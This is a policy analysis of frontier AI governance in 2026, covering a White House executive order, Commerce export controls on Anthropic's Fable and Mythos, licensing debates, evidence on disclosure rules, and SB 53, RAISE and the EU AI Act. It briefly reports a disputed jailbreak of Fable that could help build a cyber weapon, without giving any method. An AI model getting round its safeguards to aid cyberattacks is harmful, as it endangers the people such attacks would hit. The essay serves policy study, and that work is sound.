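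Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The version Trump signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the draft.

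The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

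Section 3(c) bars using the order to create a mandatory licence or permit. Trump probably could not have created one by order anyway. Mandatory permits would have needed either an existing statutory power or a new law, according to an analysis on Just Security, a law and policy site. The order provides for tests but names no result that would keep a model off the market, and it gives officials no veto. It is therefore not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it.

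### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls as a veto and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

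The two sides disagreed about the facts. Sacks said a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a "jailbreak", or a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which it said the government had already known about and were also present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

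The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

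A larger question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user only sends prompts and gets answers, without seeing the weights (the numbers that make up the model), and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

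The government could argue that access does give the technology away, since a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and use them to train its own. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues against this because the same rules exempt compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein considers the government's theory at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon.

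Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day, 19 days after the original order. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The commitment on future models may prove the most important, because it gave the government a continuing role in Anthropic's releases after a dispute about one jailbreak.

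### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its users on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as soon as possible.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes what followed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. But the White House said that week that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. The paper argues that OpenAI had little real choice because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

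The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials met representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from a Chinese business outlet, reports that the administration told the companies it would not review open-weight models for now. Only the companies at the meeting were to learn the details. Five Democratic senators had written beforehand to ask what standards the White House used and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

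In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published, but the White House had not released it by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Speed, criteria and appeal

Officials acted quickly, as an AI regulator must be able to do. The restrictions took effect within hours and lasted less than three weeks for Fable and less than two for GPT-5.6. But these times are weak evidence of how long a proper review would take, because nobody outside knows how much reviewing took place. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July that the government had justified the controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence and no report from an expert-led evaluation.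 Anthropic had said that it tested the model with officials beforehand and received assurances that the model was safe.

There was no agreed standard for deciding whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared way to rate jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could give attackers ideas and would let developers train their models to pass it. But a government can keep the test questions secret and still publish the threshold, the procedure and a summary of its reasons.

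Companies also had no clear way to appeal. The June order states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, and if the White House neither approved nor disapproved GPT-5.6, OpenAI had no decision to challenge. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiation. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the controls on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew them a week later. A lawsuit moving at the normal pace would probably have been too slow to help during a 19-day shutdown.

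None of this shows whether the restrictions made anyone safer. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the restrictions may have kept attackers from using it until Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 had the same weaknesses, withdrawing Fable removed little danger, because attackers could have used OpenAI's model instead. Fable returned with tighter safeguards, so the government's pressure changed the product. But the government has not published measurements of how easy the model was to misuse before and after the change, or any estimate of how much the shutdown harmed its users. Without such figures, outsiders cannot apply the approval rule, which compares the likely benefit of a release with the likely harm.

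### Objections to licensing and the replies

Thierer and Chilson worry mainly about delay. They cite the beta blocker propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after Europe did. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. They cite estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. They also write that a drug takes 10–15 years to go from discovery to approval, while many AI models are released and replaced within 10–15 months.

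The comparison overstates the likely delay. Most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments rather than the regulator's decision, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, and those 10–15 years include the laboratory work. A 30-day review would take up about 7–10% of the life of the AI models that Thierer and Chilson describe. That delay could still do harm, especially if the model could help hospitals find security holes in their computer systems. Regulators can reduce the harm by letting defenders use the model first, which Thierer and Chilson think is reasonable. Their objection to rules that demand proof of safety is stronger, because a review with no clear standard of proof could go on indefinitely.

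Critics also argue that licensing favors large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays that would ruin a start-up. The usual answer is to license only frontier models, whose developers already spend enormous sums. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may even depend on having only a few firms to watch. If so, licensing would work best in the concentrated industry that critics fear it would entrench.

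The White House avoided part of this problem by exempting open-weight models, which smaller firms often build on. The exemption is risky because no one can recall an open-weight model after release. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft respond that open models help defenders and prevent a few companies from controlling the market. Keeping the review rules secret has also given incumbents a new advantage, because a small developer cannot look up whether its next closed model will need review. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave large companies.

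Another objection is that requiring a licence for a system that produces text may be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Supporters can reply that testing a model's hacking ability does not involve judging anyone's opinions, and a narrow licence is probably easier to defend against this objection than a broad one. The law itself would have to keep the licence narrow, though. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

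Marcus supports licensing so that a model's risks and benefits are weighed before millions of people use it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, emphasised in a 2024 report on the FDA that such a regulator can also make firms produce information about how well their products work. Koonin replies that formal safety tests are unlikely to be effective because a model has so many uses and the technology changes so fast. That seems right for a test meant to certify a model as safe for everything, but it is less convincing when officials check for one specific capability. A developer that has to pass such a check also has a reason to fix any problems found.

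### The case for a statutory power

The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI because it expects political favouritism and regulatory capture, but it thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse. An agency acting under a statute would have to give public reasons, hear challenges and stay within the powers Congress gave it, whereas the White House could use whatever legal tool was available. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this, because the Defense Department had been trying since February to exclude it as a "supply chain risk" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

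The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of abuse. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and give it early access to a powerful model, while refusing the same access to the Democrats. If the framework were secret, others might not find out.

The think tank still accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose any restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These safeguards would apply whichever law the government relied on, so officials could not avoid them by using export controls.

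Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar days before the 12 June letter. He wanted the government to be able to block a model when outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Cato Institute also wants Congress to act, but would limit the rules to significant risks and leave more to industry. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much officials should have to show before stopping a release.

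The Center for American Progress does not specify how long a temporary restriction could last. The experience with Fable suggests that the limit should be short and that a court should hear challenges within days, because a ruling in the company's favor could otherwise come too late to help it much. The judge would also need access to the classified test results. Congress could require the restriction to lapse unless the government presented that evidence by a deadline, so that the officials who wanted to keep the model off the market would bear the consequences of delay.

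## Disclosure: how published information changes behaviour

Under a disclosure duty, officials specify what a firm must publish, and the firm decides whether to change anything. Officials don't have to judge whether a product is safe enough to sell. A pollution limit requires a factory to do something definite, whereas a published pollution figure affects the factory only if somebody reacts to it or the managers expect somebody to. Researchers have studied how often that happens in several older industries, with mixed results.

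### From publication to a safer product

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes how disclosure changes behaviour as an "action cycle". A rule requires a firm to publish facts about its products or practices. Users, who may be customers, investors, neighbours or groups acting for them, notice the facts and work out what they mean. Some users then change what they do, for instance by shopping elsewhere. The firm notices this change, works out the reason for it, and improves the product.

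A failure at any step can stop the process. If publication, understanding, action by users and a useful response from the firm each have a 70% chance of happening once the previous step has happened, all four will happen only 24% of the time.

Medical errors often go unreported, because few people are present when one happens and even the doctor may not realise it. Where hospital report cards exist, most patients ignore them and rely on their own doctors, family and friends. Workers may understand the label on a hazardous chemical but have no other job to go to. A carmaker whose sales fall because its cars tend to roll over may need three or four years to design a safer one.

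Users can also push firms in directions that legislators did not intend. Congress required nutrition labels in order to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they looked at calories and paid little attention to saturated fat. *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) concludes that disclosure works mainly when both users and firms routinely use the information in their decisions.

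Firms sometimes change their behaviour before information about them is published. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and food companies introduced healthier products well before labels became compulsory. Expecting a public reaction can therefore be enough to make firms act, and a study that measures changes only from the date of publication may miss part of the effect.

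### Self-reported pollution

The pollution figures came from the US Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. Fung and colleagues think the inventory led manufacturers to release less overall. But the factories supply the figures themselves, and some companies achieved "paper" reductions by changing how they estimated or defined their releases. Others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic.

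Journalists made matters worse by treating pounds as a measure of danger and naming the "worst polluters", which gave managers a reason to cut weight rather than risk. Suppose a factory replaces 1,000 pounds of one chemical with 100 pounds of another that is 20 times as toxic. Its reported total falls by 90%, but the hazard doubles. Readers therefore can't tell from the inventory's totals alone how much safer the neighbours became. To find out, someone other than the factory would have to measure the air and water.

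### Drinking-water reports

Since 1999, US water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. The smallest only have to provide it on request, while larger ones must publish or mail it. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It found that those required to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

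Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) later conducted a larger study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, using records from 46,900 suppliers between 1990 and 2001. They matched each supplier serving more than 500 people with a smaller one in the same region that had similar ownership, water sources and past violations, then compared how the two groups changed once the rule began. Having to publish reduced health violations by about 0.039 per supplier per year, or a third of the average. The effect appeared at once and lasted until the data ended. The researchers also tested false start dates in the four years before 1998 and found no effect, as expected if the rule caused the drop.

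The result depends partly on large suppliers. When Baker and colleagues left out all suppliers serving 10,000 people or more and controlled flexibly for size, they could no longer detect an effect. They also measured recorded violations rather than illness. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations, and an earlier study found suppliers sampling their water in ways that made violations less likely to show up. Baker and colleagues could not check for such sampling nationally because they would have needed every supplier's paper files.

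It is unclear why the reports worked. Customers can't switch to another water company, and even if they all bought bottled water, they would cut their use of piped water by perhaps 3%. In the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure as the explanation. They thought internal learning unlikely, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. But in the national data, the response hardly varied with customers' income, race or voting, which is odd if pressure from angry customers caused it. The later paper therefore favours learning, and suggests that operators who already knew about their violations got better at preventing them. Nobody has observed the operators doing this. If this explanation is right, the benefit came mostly from making managers prepare the report, and it mattered little whether customers read it.

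### Mine-safety records that were already public

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded with a section of that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banking, which requires companies registered with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on the mine-safety agency's website, so the law only brought them to investors' attention.

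*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to include safety citations in their financial reports with 23,533 mines whose owners did not. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The fall in injuries suggests that the mines became safer, and not just that inspectors became reluctant to issue citations that would appear in a financial report. Output per hour also fell in the affected coal mines, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

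Public anger after the disaster could have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones, even without the new reports. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine-safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The listed and private companies responded to that law in the same way, which makes the anger explanation less likely.

Investors seem to be part of the reason for the change. A company must file a special notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger, and share prices fell by an average of 0.41% around these filings. Mutual funds also sold shares, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that their holdings fell more than twice as much after a filing as after a notice on the agency's website alone.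 Investors using the website would have had to work out which subsidiaries and mines belonged to which company, and the average company in the study owned about 24. Top executives also had to sign off on the financial reports, so they could no longer easily say they hadn't known.

### Restaurant grades and the missing health benefit

For years, the favourite example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's hygiene grades for restaurants. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows.

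Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the health result in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

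Ho and colleagues wanted to build on the finding for a trial of their own in Seattle, and ended up disputing it. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. With data going back to 1983, Ho and colleagues could see that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by eggs from a single ranch, had struck Southern California just before that. Illness then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter safety practices. Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, makes a telling comparison:

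| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles began grading | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California and found the same "effect" of grading there, although none of those counties had changed its policy. The model also assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they moved in opposite directions. When they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the benefit disappeared.

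In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a pronounced decline compared with central and northern California, but accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation, because Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, and it would be strange for Orange County to gain twice as much in 1998 as Los Angeles County, which had the cards.

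Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so diners probably did respond to the grades. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to show that kitchens became cleaner and that inspectors had not merely become more generous. Without that evidence, it is again unclear whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, notes that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego.

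### Does anybody read it?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandated disclosure as a whole had been a "spectacular failure". For disclosure to work, they argued, legislators must pick the right facts, firms must explain them clearly, and people must read, understand and use them. Most people don't want to become experts on every loan, operation and contract. A full account is too long to absorb, a short one leaves out things that matter, and people have hundreds of other disclosures to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think legislators keep adding disclosures anyway because they cost the government little and provoke less opposition than a ban, even when a ban or some other rule would do more good.

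Supporters of disclosure concede much of this. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen policies and called such policies "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". The restaurant grade card had been the obvious counterexample, since a single letter at the door avoids nearly every problem that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. The finding that the cards improved health has not held up, which strengthens the critics' case.

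A disclosure can change behaviour even if ordinary people don't read it, as long as somebody else reads it for them. US banks have to publish their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers study the data, but advocacy groups have used it to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate better practices. Regulators also consider it when a bank applies to merge with another, and researchers have found that banks tend to improve their lending before they apply. Fung and colleagues rate this as one of the most effective disclosure systems they studied. In San Francisco, the review site Yelp began showing official hygiene scores, and *Digitizing Disclosure*, a conference paper on the project, reports that purchase intentions fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores relative to the others.

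Intermediaries and consumers need different information. A diner wants a single letter grade, whereas an advocacy group or a fund manager wants detailed figures that are comparable across firms. Intermediaries also have their own interests, and Fung and colleagues warn that an environmental group might exaggerate a threat to attract members. Still, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument seems much stronger against forms meant for consumers than against data meant for professionals.

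Disclosure also seems more likely to change behaviour when the reader has some legal power. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article based on case studies, finds that information rules often fail to change behaviour and that those backed by legal mechanisms show the most promise. The other evidence fits this fairly well, since water violations and unsafe mines were already illegal, and government inspectors wrote the mine citations and restaurant scores. These studies measure what publication adds to a working system of standards and inspection, and provide much less evidence of what it would achieve alone. That is a serious gap for AI, where developers mostly test their own models and have few binding safety standards to violate.

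### Industries that held back what they knew

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice on governing advanced AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the examples of two industries that concealed their own research.

Cigarette companies confirmed in internal studies that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line on the packet saying that smoking might be hazardous, which was what the companies had lobbied for. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release their internal documents and led to a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

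The oil industry received a report in 1968 linking carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and Exxon's scientists later made good predictions of global warming. An engineer told an American Petroleum Institute task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months later, in 1980, the institute nevertheless published a booklet that played down the risk.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers need access to what companies know, but that "transparency alone is insufficient", because companies can still distort the public's understanding of available evidence. They want independent experts to check companies' claims. The tobacco case supports their conclusion. The US Surgeon General publicly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but the industry kept contesting the link.

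A disclosure duty would have had a limited effect, because outside scientists had found the danger of cigarettes independently and academic climate projections agreed with Exxon's. Publishing the companies' internal research would have exposed their dishonesty, and perhaps brought stronger rules sooner, but it would not have revealed a danger unknown to science. The report's more hopeful examples are pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, which the US government made compulsory in new cars in 1968. In all three, governments set requirements for the product, so these examples support binding standards more than disclosure.

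Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many have published safety frameworks. They add that people can protect themselves by giving up cigarettes but can't opt out of AI's effects on society. This weakens the usual link between disclosure and company behaviour, because the customers who read a disclosure may not be the people at risk. A business might even prefer a more dangerous model if it is more capable. Pressure on the developer would then have to come from investors, regulators or courts.

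Disclosure could in one respect matter more for AI than it would have for cigarettes, because outsiders cannot study a model that a company keeps in-house. But the tobacco and oil companies had already done research showing that their products were harmful, while an AI developer may not have looked for harms. If a law requires developers to publish the results of any tests they run but doesn't specify which tests to run, they can avoid having to report bad results by testing less.

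## Disclosure by AI developers: laws, safety frameworks and compliance

California, New York and the European Union all require large AI developers to write down how they manage the worst risks from their models, mainly in a safety framework, and to disclose this to the public, officials or both. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. There is some evidence about what companies disclose, but much less about whether disclosure has made them more careful.

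### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a much stricter law, SB 1047. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some cheaper fine-tuned ones. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely, and placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, reports that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

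Newsom then commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on transparency. Legislators narrowed it further before it passed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), they addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

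Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It still applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it has the same weakness he cited when he vetoed the earlier bill.

### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a short transparency report whenever they release a new model above the threshold. Every report must include basics such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

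These larger companies must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, and the risks of using a model in-house. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Companies also send confidential summaries of the risks from in-house use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

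SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law therefore doesn't require the developer of an image generator to tell the public anything about fake intimate images.

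SB 53 sets no standard for how good the tests or safeguards must be, as the California Assembly analysis points out. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement the law, explains that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives officials some means of checking their claims. This produces evidence for later rules without writing today's methods into law.

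If a company's framework promises a specific test, SB 53 makes it harder for the company to avoid bad results by testing less. The company would have to either break the promise, which is illegal, or publish a weaker framework and justify the change. If the promise was vague, the company can drop the test without doing either.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up close to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade news site The Paypers. Legislators also removed a requirement to use outside evaluators, and developers will only have to disclose whether they used any.

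The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. A company that signs the Code gives its safety framework, and every update, to the EU's AI Office.

| | SB 53 | RAISE | EU AI Act and Code |
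|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the fullest duties | Above 10^26 operations, from developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Above 10^25 operations, or any model the AI Office designates |
| What the public gets | Framework, and a report with each new model | Framework, possibly redacted | Framework, possibly redacted or summarised |
| What goes to officials | Incident reports and summaries of risks from in-house use | Incident reports | Incident reports, the framework and its updates |
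| Harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Similar to SB 53 | Also single deaths, disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights |

The EU system relies more on disclosure to a regulator and less on disclosure to the public. In older industries, disclosure seems to have worked best where the reader had expertise and some legal power, which favors the EU's approach. But academics and journalists cannot check a document that only the AI Office has seen in full.

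### Where nine sets of rules agree

CSIS compared the EU Code and six American state bills, including SB 1047, with two documents that have no legal force: the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish some version of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Almost all also cover the security of model weights.

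The nine differ much more on which companies, models and harms to include. All the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over AI. Only the EU Code covers risks to society such as large-scale manipulation.

This agreement is weaker evidence that safety frameworks work than nine independent judgments would be. CSIS found that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped to shape the different texts. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report and vice-chaired the group that drafted the EU Code's transparency section. CSIS also observes that the strictest state proposals failed, while those closest to what companies already did became law. The shared provisions therefore show what the industry would accept, but not how much they reduce risk.

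### Which models the thresholds reach

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a response to an OpenAI proposal for common limits on AI development and was not about California's SB 53, but the California and New York laws use the same 10^26 threshold.

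SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Kaplan's figure apparently includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on social media to that effect. If the figure left out this training, it would mean little for the law.

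Most of the Claude models of 2026 are then not "frontier models" under California law, and Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to publish a transparency report when it released them. The law probably still covers the company, because one model above the threshold is enough. A commenter on the same post thinks that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. In that case, Anthropic would have to publish a framework, but the framework would have to apply only to those larger models. Anthropic has published safety reports on smaller models anyway, so for those models the public is relying on the company's voluntary practice more than on the law.

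Estimates from outside the companies were similar. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which CSIS names as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. All of these models would be subject to the EU's fullest duties, but only the top three would meet the threshold in California's SB 53. The figures are estimates because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computation they used. If a developer publishes no transparency report, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it broke the law or was never subject to it.

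The rules for counting computation leave another gap. A company could spend 5 × 10^26 operations on a large model that it keeps in-house, then use that model's answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^25 operations, a technique called distillation. SB 53 does not mention the computation behind the larger model's answers, so on a plain reading the smaller model is below the threshold and the company can release it without a report. The smaller model exceeds the EU Act's threshold of 10^25 on its own training alone, and the Act's preamble also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. An earlier version of RAISE had a separate, lower threshold for distilled models, but legislators removed it. CSIS thinks they may have realised that a rule naming one technique would miss others.

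As training methods improve, models below any fixed computation threshold will become more capable. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train now will take about 3 × 10^25 in two years. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the first model, though both could do the same harm. The biggest companies also keep training larger models, so the number above the threshold can rise even as some dangerous ones fall below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

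Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOPs would bring many more models under the law. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected to a proposed federal threshold at that level, saying it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercuts that comparison, at least for Anthropic's models. The concern about costs is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would exempt most small firms. That exemption is risky, because a small firm can also build a dangerous model.

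The EU partly avoids the problem by letting the AI Office designate a model below the threshold. The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026 on whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. Under the law, the department is to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. Requiring developers to publish their training computation, or at least to give it to the state, would help with verification whatever threshold the legislature chooses.

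### How much companies disclose

The broadest measure of what AI companies disclose is an annual index by academics at Stanford and elsewhere. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, computation, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

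Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote the indicators, giving more weight to topics such as how companies acquire their data, and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Six companies did not submit a report on their own practices, so the researchers had to search for public information instead. But adding companies does not explain the whole drop, because Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

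The companies were relatively open about testing for dangerous capabilities, but they often described their methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, three months before SB 53 took effect. The index is therefore a baseline for judging the law, and a later edition could show whether companies disclose more under it.

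Even a complete disclosure may be impossible to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the summaries of training data that the EU Act and a separate California law require. Someone who can only question the finished model cannot reliably discover what data went into it, because a model can learn from a document without repeating it. The summaries may also be too general for their purpose. If a summary states only that the data includes personal information, people cannot find out whether theirs is there without some way to search the dataset.

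### What the frameworks promise

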